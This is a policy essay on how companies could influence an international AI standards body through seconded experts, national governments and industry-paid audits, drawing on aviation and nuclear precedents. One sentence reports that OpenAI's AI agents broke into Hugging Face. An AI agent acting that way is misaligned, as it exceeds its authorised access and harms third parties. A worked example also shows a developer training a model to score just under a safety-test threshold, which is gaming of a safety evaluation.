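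Two American schemes from 2025 are closer to secondment. In June, the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, who kept their company jobs. In December, the government announced the US Tech Force, a program to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. Partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, could nominate employees and promised to consider participants for jobs afterwards. The Tech Force isn't strictly secondment, because the government pays the participants, but a nominated employee would have much the same reason as a secondee to avoid upsetting the company.

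Companies can also fund experts they don't employ. In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that helped to fund six fellows with AI expertise in US Senate offices, through a scientific association. Lending their own staff to federal agencies is harder, because the main American law on such loans covers universities, other levels of government and some non-profit organisations, but not companies.

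An AI standards body could ask governments to lend it experts, as ICAO and the IAEA do, but governments would have few to lend. The United States recruits many of the cost-free experts it sends to the IAEA through its national laboratories, which have worked on nuclear technology since the 1940s. In AI, a government would have to give up someone from a small safety institute or nominate someone from a developer. A developer's employee would arrive as the government's secondee, and other states might not realise that the person could return to a job at OpenAI or Google.

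### An engineer drafts a threshold

Suppose an AI standards body has copied both agencies' secondment rules. It needs a test of models' cyberattack skills, and any model that scores above a threshold must have extra safeguards before release. A developer's engineer, sponsored by the home government, joins for two years to draft the test and propose the threshold.

The developer expects its next model to score 45%, and adding the safeguards would delay the release by months. Experts with no stake would set the threshold at 40%. The engineer proposes 50%, arguing that scores vary between runs and that a lower threshold would burden harmless models. The argument is reasonable, and the engineer may well believe it.

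| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest declaration (ICAO) | The engineer's job and shares at the developer | The expected score of 45%, which is a trade secret |
| Ban on outside instructions (both agencies) | A request from the developer for a threshold of 50% | An engineer who knows what the developer wants without being told |
| Bar on taking decisions (both agencies) | The engineer approving the threshold | The engineer writing the number that others approve |
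| Bar on formulating policy (IAEA, type A) | Possibly the drafting of the threshold | Anything the body classes as technical work |
| At least three candidates (IAEA, type A) | A plainly unsuitable nominee | Three nominees from the same developer |
| Six-month wait (ICAO) | A quick move to a paid job at the body | A return to the developer the next day |

The declaration is the most useful of these rules because the supervisor then knows to check the draft. But the supervisor still can't tell how biased the draft is. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows the size of the expert's bias, whereas here the size depends on a score that the engineer probably has a duty to the employer to keep secret. The supervisor could move the engineer to another test, but would then lose the expertise that justified the secondment.

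Reviewers might catch the problem at a later stage. A rival developer whose next model would score 60% needs the safeguards under either threshold, so it has good reason to ask why a competitor's model should be exempt. However, the rival would have to see the draft and guess that the threshold mattered. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission normally looks only at controversial issues in its first review, and a threshold of 50% might not look controversial to anyone outside the engineer's company.

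When the loan ends, the engineer returns to the developer knowing how the test works and perhaps which tasks it contains. The developer could then train a model to score just under 50% without making it any safer. A duty of confidentiality would forbid the engineer from revealing the tasks, but the body would struggle to prove a breach. The body would do better to keep the final tasks from all secondees.

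### Weighing competence against conflict

Refusing the biased engineer's help could still leave the public worse off. Suppose the body, working alone, sets a threshold of 40% but writes a test that allows too few attempts, so every model scores 15 points lower than it should. A model would then reach the threshold only if its true score were at least 55%. The engineer's standard, an accurate test with a threshold of 50%, would be stricter. The developer's own model would avoid safeguards under either standard, but a model with a true score of 52% would need them only under the engineer's. If the body's test had scored models only five points too low, its effective threshold would have been 45%, and the body would have done better without the engineer.

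The standards body could keep most of the benefit of secondment by having the seconded engineer design the test, which takes frontier expertise, and having people with no stake in the result set the threshold, which is largely a judgement about acceptable risk. A strict reading of the IAEA's rule against seconded experts formulating policy would lead to the same division of work.

This wouldn't remove the conflict completely, because the test's design also affects the scores. An engineer who wanted a lower score for their employer's model could allow fewer attempts instead of raising the threshold. A safety institute could catch this by running the test on existing models with different numbers of attempts.

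A rule on when experts can return to their sponsor would need more care, because a long ban would make conflicts of interest less likely but would also drive away the people with the most recent experience. Findlay describes how the IAEA lost top experts who would not leave their jobs for a one-year contract with no guarantee of renewal. Secondment solves that problem by letting experts keep their jobs, but those jobs also give them a conflict of interest.

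A narrower rule would let the engineer return to the developer immediately but bar them, for perhaps a year, from helping its models pass the test the engineer had drafted. Outsiders would find this hard to police, but the developer could commit to it in writing before the loan began. The body could also publish each secondee's name, regular employer, source of pay and drafting tasks. This would take little effort and would help rival developers and other governments decide which drafts to read most closely.

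## States that speak for their national champions

If a company has no observer seat and no engineer on loan to the secretariat, its government may still argue for it. A national champion is a company whose success a government treats as a national interest and defends abroad. That government can also vote in the company's favor, which observers and secondees cannot do.

A government and a company can take the same position for several reasons. Sometimes the state owns the company. Russia owns Rosatom, which runs the country's nuclear plants and exports reactors, so a Russian delegate discussing reactor safety represents the company's owner. Sometimes the state adopts the company's position, for instance after a manufacturer persuades officials who had no view of their own. Sometimes the two simply agree, for example because cheap electricity suits both the government and the owners of the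 power plants.

Only adoption, where a government takes up a company's position, is clearly influence, in the sense that the standard would have been different without the company's efforts. Ownership is ambiguous, because a ministry can overrule a company it owns as easily as it can speak for it. If the government and the company merely agree, the government would have taken the same position without any lobbying. Other delegations usually can't tell which of these has happened, since they hear only what the government wants.

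### Seats for the states with the strongest industries

Both agencies give states with large industries an advantage on their governing bodies. The Chicago Convention requires ICAO's members to give adequate representation on the Council to the states "of chief importance in air transport", and about ten of the 36 seats go to this group. The group normally includes the home countries of Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and Bombardier. These states must still win election, and Russia lost its seat in 2022, seven months after it invaded Ukraine.

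Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board of Governors designates for the next Board the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in any region that those ten leave out. In practice this fills 13 of the 35 seats, and the General Conference, where all members vote, elects the other 22. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations, reports that 13 of the 23 seats on the first Board, in 1957, were designated. The designated states' share has fallen from 57% to 37%.

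Several governments disliked the idea from the start. When the Statute was being drafted in 1956, India warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. (India then received a designated seat as the most advanced state in South Asia.) Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Mayhew recounts that Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had rich uranium mines, instead argued that producers of nuclear raw material had a right to seats because the agency could not exist without them.

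Egypt's objection still applies, because the Statute contains no measure of "most advanced". The sitting Board decides which states qualify, and it doesn't always decide on technical grounds. In 1977 it gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid.

An AI standards body with the same rule would certainly seat the United States and China. The other seats would depend heavily on the measure it chose. Switzerland and Singapore rank high on AI researchers per head, and the Netherlands could make Belgium's argument, since the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that produce the most advanced chips. The rule would also be hard to update. In 1984 the IAEA's members adopted an amendment that made room for China among the designated states, but it didn't take effect until 1990, and the ranking of AI developers can change several times in six years. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the Board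 has still not entered into force.

A reserved seat gives a state early and regular access to decisions, but not a veto. Board seats hardly mattered in the main dispute over nuclear safety rules since the Fukushima accident.

### Switzerland's proposal after Fukushima

Japan belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on peer review rather than technical benchmarks and had 77 parties by 2015. In 2010 Japan reported that it was implementing the convention properly. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people fled.

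Hibbs (2015) reports in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Russia and Switzerland first proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to the convention's article on plant design and construction. Designers would have to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The controversial part was the amendment's second sentence, "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants".

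At a review meeting in spring 2014, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a diplomatic conference on the amendment. American officials complained that the Europeans had ambushed them by calling the vote. A working group then met eight times under Rafael Grossi, Argentina's ambassador and later head of the IAEA. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the group's participants thought the conference should decide by consensus, which in effect gave every party a veto.

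Even without that rule, the amendment would have been hard to bring into force. It needed a two-thirds majority to pass and then ratification by three-quarters of the parties. With 77 parties, that meant 58 ratifications, so 20 governments could have blocked it by not ratifying.

By October 2014 the United States and Russia were working together to block the amendment, according to eight European and American diplomats cited in Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response*. The conference met for one day, 9 February 2015. The parties concluded that they couldn't agree on it and unanimously adopted a substitute, the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety.

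| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that ratified it | Political commitment |
| New plants | Prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination | Similar aims, and also avoid early releases |
| Existing plants | Apply the same objectives and make "appropriate" improvements | Assess safety regularly and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements |
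| Follow-up | The convention's existing peer review | Peer review of the technical criteria each state uses |

The declaration covers new plants in at least as much detail as the amendment. It has less legal force and sets a weaker standard for existing plants, whose operators can now argue that an upgrade isn't reasonably practicable.

### How far industry interest explains the result

Countries with older reactors, including the United States, argued that the amendment would force them to close plants, because modern safety features would be too expensive, and sometimes impossible, to add. Opponents also said that it would get stuck in national parliaments (The Japan Times, 2015). American and Russian officials said that imposing the EU's standards everywhere would be divisive, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. The United States also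 worried that the amendment would make its cheaper approach look like a lack of concern for safety.

The cost argument was serious. Bloomberg reported that the French company EDF was spending about $13 billion on upgrades to 59 reactors after Fukushima, while American utilities planned to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100. That is about $220 million per reactor in France and $30 million in the United States. Raising American spending to the French level would have cost another $19 billion or so. This is only a rough guide to what the amendment might have cost, because the parties hadn't settled what it would require in practice.

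Governments' positions mostly followed these costs. European operators already had to make expensive upgrades, so a worldwide rule would have cost them little more. China and India, which were building many new reactors, gave the amendment some support, though they had earlier opposed compulsory standards. The United States had the largest fleet, much of it old, and its plants were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas.

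Reactor manufacturers, whose designs meet the same safety goal in different ways, also lobbied directly. Westinghouse's AP1000 is meant to hold a molten core inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and the Russian VVER-1000 have a "core catcher" outside it. Companies urged their governments to make sure the new rules would not single out their own design as unsafe or favour a competitor's. Hibbs says only that these concerns "may have affected" how governments responded.

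Other evidence counts against the idea that states simply obeyed their industries. European governments supported the Swiss amendment even though European nuclear companies also feared that governments would ignore the differences between old and new reactors. Russia first asked for compulsory standards and then helped to defeat the amendment, but it owned its nuclear industry throughout, so ownership alone can't explain both positions. The US government also had its own reasons, having rejected compulsory standards on grounds of sovereignty before the amendment existed.

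Bloomberg quotes Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, as saying that the initiative had failed to improve safety worldwide and that the resistance was "mainly politically motivated", although he added that many countries feared massive costs. But in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a news item from his own agency, ENSI, he called the same result a success for Switzerland. The declaration does contain principles from the Swiss text, but "success" overstates the result, because the proposed binding rule became voluntary.

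The operators' costs probably explain why the United States opposed the amendment. But neither Hibbs nor Bloomberg shows that American operators told the delegation what to say, and a government worried about electricity prices could have reached the same view on its own. Industry interest also doesn't explain why the opposition succeeded. A treaty without the United States would have missed nearly a quarter of the world's 438 reactors at the time. Grossi warned the conference against a "two tiered, two speed" regime, and supporters of the amendment evidently preferred a weak text that everyone accepted.

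Differences in expertise explain little of the outcome. Switzerland consulted engineers, regulators and diplomats from more than 50 countries before making its proposal, and the European states had many reactor specialists.

### Relying on the home state's approval

In aviation, a manufacturer's home state can help it without having to persuade other states, because foreign regulators usually rely on the state where an aircraft was designed and check only selected points themselves. The FAA, the US regulator, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and regulators abroad accepted the aircraft largely because of that approval. Two 737 MAXs crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and several regulators insisted on their own reviews before letting it fly again.

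Trager and colleagues' plan, in which an international body certifies whole jurisdictions, would create a similar dependence in AI. A country without a safety institute would have to accept an American approval of an OpenAI model, because it could not repeat the tests. It might discover a weakness in the American process only after an accident.

### OpenAI asks the United States to lead

On 21 September 2026, two days before Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which includes a section headed "The United States should lead". The paper proposes a mechanism to connect national and international standards for frontier AI, along with common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. It focuses particularly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors.

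Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI's proposed effort would build on the safety institutes of ten countries, including the UK, France, Japan, India and Kenya. It would develop standards through the American centre, then called CAISI, and national industry bodies. The standards could cover how much research AI does inside a company, which automated processes should trigger human review, and how to grade incidents by severity. OpenAI wants independent experts and academics consulted, and says the standards should not favour any company, country or business model.

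Choosing the American centre makes that neutrality harder to achieve, because its duties include promoting American dominance of international standards. An institute in Nairobi or Paris would work through an agency instructed to protect OpenAI and its American competitors.

OpenAI also says that its proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory pre-release review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*). Each government would decide whether to put them into law. The paper compares this with aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. The comparison leaves out that ICAO members must report where their rules differ from ICAO standards, and that national authorities approve aircraft before they carry passengers. OpenAI's proposal is closer to the IAEA's safety standards, which states can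 ignore.

At home the company has asked for more than it has internationally. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's policy statement of 9 September, calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories with the most capable systems. It adds that the United States needs credible domestic standards to lead internationally. A company can reasonably want binding national laws and flexible international standards, because Congress can correct a bad law more easily than 190 states can correct a bad treaty. But the arrangement would also suit a developer with good access in Washington, because it could concentrate on one government, which would then take the text abroad.

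OpenAI has long described its own success as a national interest. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, it presented AI as a competition between America and a Chinese Communist Party determined to lead the world by 2030. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman, in a July 2026 op-ed, proposed a US-led forum that would set safety standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access to American models would then be a reward for accepting American-led standards. But he also wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories themselves and protect against commercial pressure, so the proposal is not only about selling American models.

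It is too early to say whether the US government has adopted OpenAI's position. The weekend before the paper appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. They would need to define such incidents, and on the Monday OpenAI offered a way to classify them. This resembles lobbying as Hall and Deardorff describe it, in which a company does staff work for officials who already share its aim. Curi (2026), a reporter, expected in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* that industry recommendations would heavily inform the American approach to China. An American negotiating text that used OpenAI's severity levels would be better evidence than this forecast.

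### France and Mistral

France's defence of Mistral AI in 2023 shows that a company doesn't have to lead the field to become a national champion. Mistral, a Paris start-up, was months old when the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Germany also had its own start-up to consider, Aleph Alpha.

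Mistral had argued publicly that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022, so it is plausible that the French government adopted the company's position. But the government had wanted a European rival to the American technology companies long before Mistral existed, so it might have objected to the rules without any prompting.

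France got part of what it wanted. The December 2023 deal kept binding rules for general-purpose models, but it reserved the heaviest duties for the most powerful ones and exempted many open-source models from some of the paperwork. Mistral released many of its models openly.

If the three governments had got everything they wanted, the lighter rules would have covered OpenAI and Google as well. So large foreign developers can benefit when a government protects a small domestic one. In February 2024, soon after the member states had approved the compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled because they had heard so many arguments about Europe's independence.

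In an AI standards body, many states without a leading developer could behave as France did. They might protect a company they hoped would catch up by supporting a threshold high enough to exempt it.

### Governments that act against their own developers

US federal and state authorities have investigated and sued the country's frontier developers this year. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that Anthropic warned the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

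These actions, like the federal government's blocking of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, suggest that American authorities do not simply serve the country's AI companies. But neither the FTC nor California would represent the United States in an AI standards body. The White House and the State and Commerce departments would probably decide the delegation's position, and they could defend a company abroad while another agency investigated it at home.

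The US government has already defended Google against a foreign regulator. In April 2025 the US Justice Department won an American court ruling that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market. But when the European Commission fined Google over its advertising business that September, President Trump threatened the EU with trade retaliation.

A government can also be selective about which developers it supports. A delegation might work hard for a developer whose executives the president trusts and do nothing for one that has fallen out with the administration. The neglected company would then have a strong reason to seek its own observer seat or help from the government of another country where it has large offices.

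### When the host states are rivals or stay outside

The United States and China host nearly all frontier developers, so an AI standards body would depend heavily on how the two countries behaved towards each other. If both joined, their rivalry could help the other members, because experts from each country would have the knowledge and motive to challenge self-serving claims by the other's developers, like the opposed experts in Krishna and Morgan's model.

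The nuclear case suggests that this would not always work. In 2014 the crisis in Ukraine had brought relations between the United States and Russia to their worst since the Cold War, yet the two countries worked together against a rule that would have been expensive for both. American and Chinese delegates might likewise argue bitterly about whose test to use but agree that no test should delay a release. Members without a frontier developer would then have to push for stricter rules themselves, with fewer experts.

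If only one of the United States and China joined, its developers would face fewer informed opponents, and the other country would probably support a separate body. OpenAI's paper lists the institutes of ten countries, not including China, although OpenAI had earlier backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune (2026). China has its own plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. If there were two bodies, each country's developers could have their home state as the most powerful member of one, and could warn that strict rules would drive countries to the other.

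The United States and China could also both stay outside, as they did when 21 countries signed September's call for an international institution. Their developers would then lose their governments' votes, but the two governments might still influence the body. The United States refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, mainly because of its rules on deep-seabed mining. In 1994 other states rewrote those rules to meet most of the American objections, but three decades later the United States had still not ratified the convention. Members of an AI standards body might make similar concessions to attract the two countries whose companies they most wanted to cover.

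They would have some power of their own if they acted together. Developers want to sell in Europe, Japan and Canada, which could require foreign models to meet the body's standards. This would work better for a group of large markets than for one made up mainly of small ones.

The strength of this channel therefore depends mainly on state power. The United States defeated the Swiss amendment because other countries wanted the United States in the treaty, and it could block AI proposals in the same way even if every member had an excellent safety institute. Expertise matters more earlier, when the government decides what to ask for. American diplomats dealing with reactors could consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's large staff, but on AI they would have a small, poorly funded centre, and OpenAI would be ready to help them write their position.

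## Audits run or paid for by industry

Once states have adopted a standard, someone has to check whether companies follow it. In a private audit, a non-governmental auditor does this, and the company or its industry association chooses or pays the auditor. The auditor partly decides what the standard means in practice. If an AI standards body required developers to monitor their AI agents "adequately", for example, the auditor would judge whether a developer's monitoring system was good enough. A developer that could choose a lenient auditor would have less need to weaken the standard itself.

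An audited company's control over the audit depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who sees the result. Aviation and nuclear power each have one audit scheme run by industry and one run by an international agency.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA's operational safety audit of airlines | For most of its history the airline, from firms that IATA accredits | The airline | Anyone can see which airlines passed; the full report needs the airline's consent |
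| WANO's peer reviews of nuclear plants | WANO, mostly from other operators' staff | Operators, through WANO | The operator and WANO |
| ICAO's audits of states | ICAO | Mostly ICAO | Anyone can see the scores |
| IAEA review missions to nuclear plants | The IAEA, after the state invites a mission | The IAEA and the host country | Usually the public, after 90 days, unless the state objects |

IATA started its audit in 2003, and over 400 airlines are on its register. Auditors check an airline against several hundred requirements, many of which come from ICAO's standards. WANO, the nuclear operators' association, dates from 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. About once every four years, it sends engineers and managers from other operators to watch each plant at work for two or three weeks.

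The two public schemes examine different things. ICAO audits governments, not airlines. The IAEA sends experts into plants, but only by invitation, and many of those experts work at plants in other countries. It uses the same kind of people as WANO, but the agency picks the team, and a state has to ask if it wants the report kept secret.

### How a private audit gains public force

IATA can remove an airline from its register, and registration is a condition of membership, but it can't ground an airline. Its audit matters more because governments rely on it. American airlines that sell seats on a foreign partner's flights must check that the partner is safe, and since 2004 the FAA has let them use IATA's audit to do so. A foreign airline that fails the audit can therefore lose American business without any American official inspecting it.

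This arrangement saves the regulator a lot of travel, but it also gives official weight to requirements that IATA wrote and no government voted on. An AI standards body with few inspectors, or a small state with no AI safety institute, would be tempted to do the same. If they did, whoever wrote the auditors' checklist would have written part of the standard.

Private reviews can have financial consequences too. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. INPO grades its members' plants, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

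Auditing also gives an industry body knowledge it can draw on to advise states when they revise a standard. The IAEA has welcomed more participation by WANO in its work, particularly in developing safety standards, according to NucNet. WANO's reviewers have been inside nearly every nuclear power plant in the world, so its advice on what goes wrong is useful. But the reviews are confidential, so a government that doubts the advice can't check the evidence behind it.

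### What confidentiality buys and costs

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that it makes people candid, because a plant manager who expects the report to appear in a newspaper will show visitors only the parts of the plant that work. AI developers would also cite trade secrets and security as reasons for secrecy.

The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is evidence both for and against industry-run audits. INPO's reviewers had privately criticised the plant's management before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut it in March 1987. But the plant's owner had changed little in response to the criticism, and people living nearby knew nothing of it. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to the owner's board that the company's approach to management had not changed, and its top executives soon left. By then the plant had been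 closed for most of a year, which must have made the letter harder to ignore.

Secrecy also makes it hard to see what an audit leaves out. Before the Fukushima accident, WANO's reviews mostly covered how staff ran a plant, with little on its design or its readiness for a severe accident. WANO has since widened the scope of its reviews.

ICAO began auditing states in 1996 under a voluntary and confidential programme, made the audits compulsory in 1999, and won states' agreement in 2006 to publish the results on its website. Governments dislike embarrassment as much as companies do, so this suggests an audit scheme can keep working when its results are published. It is weaker evidence that companies would be as frank as states, because ICAO's auditors mostly examine laws, staffing and procedures, which are harder to hide than a flaw in a product.

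### The Gujarat experiment

Publishing a report doesn't help if the report is false. The best evidence on whether companies' payments corrupt their auditors comes from a field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

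Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a certified firm, which visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports.

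Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
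2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The typical repeat, or "back-check", came ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

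Toward the end of the study, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the audit readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

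The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so better firms joining the experiment can't fully explain the improvement. Some false reporting remained, since particle readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

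Plants under the new system also polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It ordered closure or cut off power in most cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom for small violations, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

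The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For instance, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and lenient auditors would still attract business if plants could choose whom to hire.

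According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, Gujarat's regulator adopted the random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks as policy in 2012 but did not apply them until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also reports that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment.

### How far the result transfers to AI

The experiment shows that certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of being struck off may achieve little while the company picks and pays the auditor. This is a useful warning for AI audit proposals, which rely heavily on such safeguards. The positive result is harder to apply to AI, because it involved smoke readings, which a second team can repeat within days and compare numerically.

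Parts of an AI audit, like a smoke reading, can be checked by repeating the measurement. An AI safety institute could, for example, repeat an auditor's count of how often a model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Other parts call for judgement, such as whether managers would really delay a release after a bad result. An AI auditor who wanted to please a client could test fewer things, or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement, without inventing any data. A back-check that only repeated the auditor's tests would find nothing wrong.

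The payment problem extends beyond measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. A credit rating is an opinion about future risk, so it resembles an AI audit more than a pollution reading does.

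The plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because an accurate audit report could lead to closure. If nobody can penalise a developer for bad audit results, better auditors might produce more accurate reports without making any model safer.

A standards body could easily compare prices with costs in the same way by requiring auditors to disclose their fees and the hours and computing power they used. An auditor whose fee was lower than the cost of the tests it reported would need to explain the difference.

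### The White House Accord

Six companies are about to choose auditors under a voluntary agreement with the US government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

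- Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized part of the terms in almost the same words in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

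In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December they are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

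Judged by the three questions, this audit is about as private as an audit can be. The company chooses the auditor and presumably pays it, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. IATA at least publishes a list of the airlines that pass.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the internal standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Until an outside body writes common standards, an auditor can confirm that a company does what it promised, but a company that promised little would pass easily.

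The accord could still matter a great deal to an international body, because it gives six large companies auditors, contracts and habits before any such body exists. States that later needed a way to check compliance would find one already running, and accepting its results would be much cheaper than building their own system. Mascellino reports that, according to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

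### Proposals for stricter frontier audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for AI audits, came out eight months before the accord. It defines a frontier audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. Brundage now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The contributors also include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain work if the proposal were adopted.

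Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing a finished model can't reveal whether someone could steal it, how the company uses more advanced models internally, or who can overrule the safety team. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers know how much the auditors took on trust. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 involves more access and fewer assumptions, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, partly because nobody can reliably track a developer's computing power to check for models it hasn't disclosed.

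Practice fell well short of this at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of tests and whether anyone published the results. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's systems, which is the closest AI has come to a WANO peer review.

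Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee must never depend on its findings, but they don't think this rule is enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the company, with progress by the end of 2026. Under the accord, six companies must hire auditors of their own choosing by the same date.

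One proposal would leave most audits to private organisations but have governments set minimum rules and punish negligence. It is modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. An AI equivalent could accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation. The accord includes nothing similar.

### Licensed private regulators

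In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private organisations more power. A government would set an outcome, such as a low rate of accidents, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Companies would have to hire and pay one of these regulators, which would write detailed requirements, monitor compliance and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019, when Clark worked for OpenAI.

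One proposal would have governments choose the goals of AI regulation and private regulators compete to find the best methods. Its proponents argue that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that leaving the rules to industry bodies puts choices about public values in private hands. A private regulator could hold licences from several countries and apply similar methods in all of them without a treaty. Under this plan, an AI standards body might set the outcomes or the conditions for a licence.

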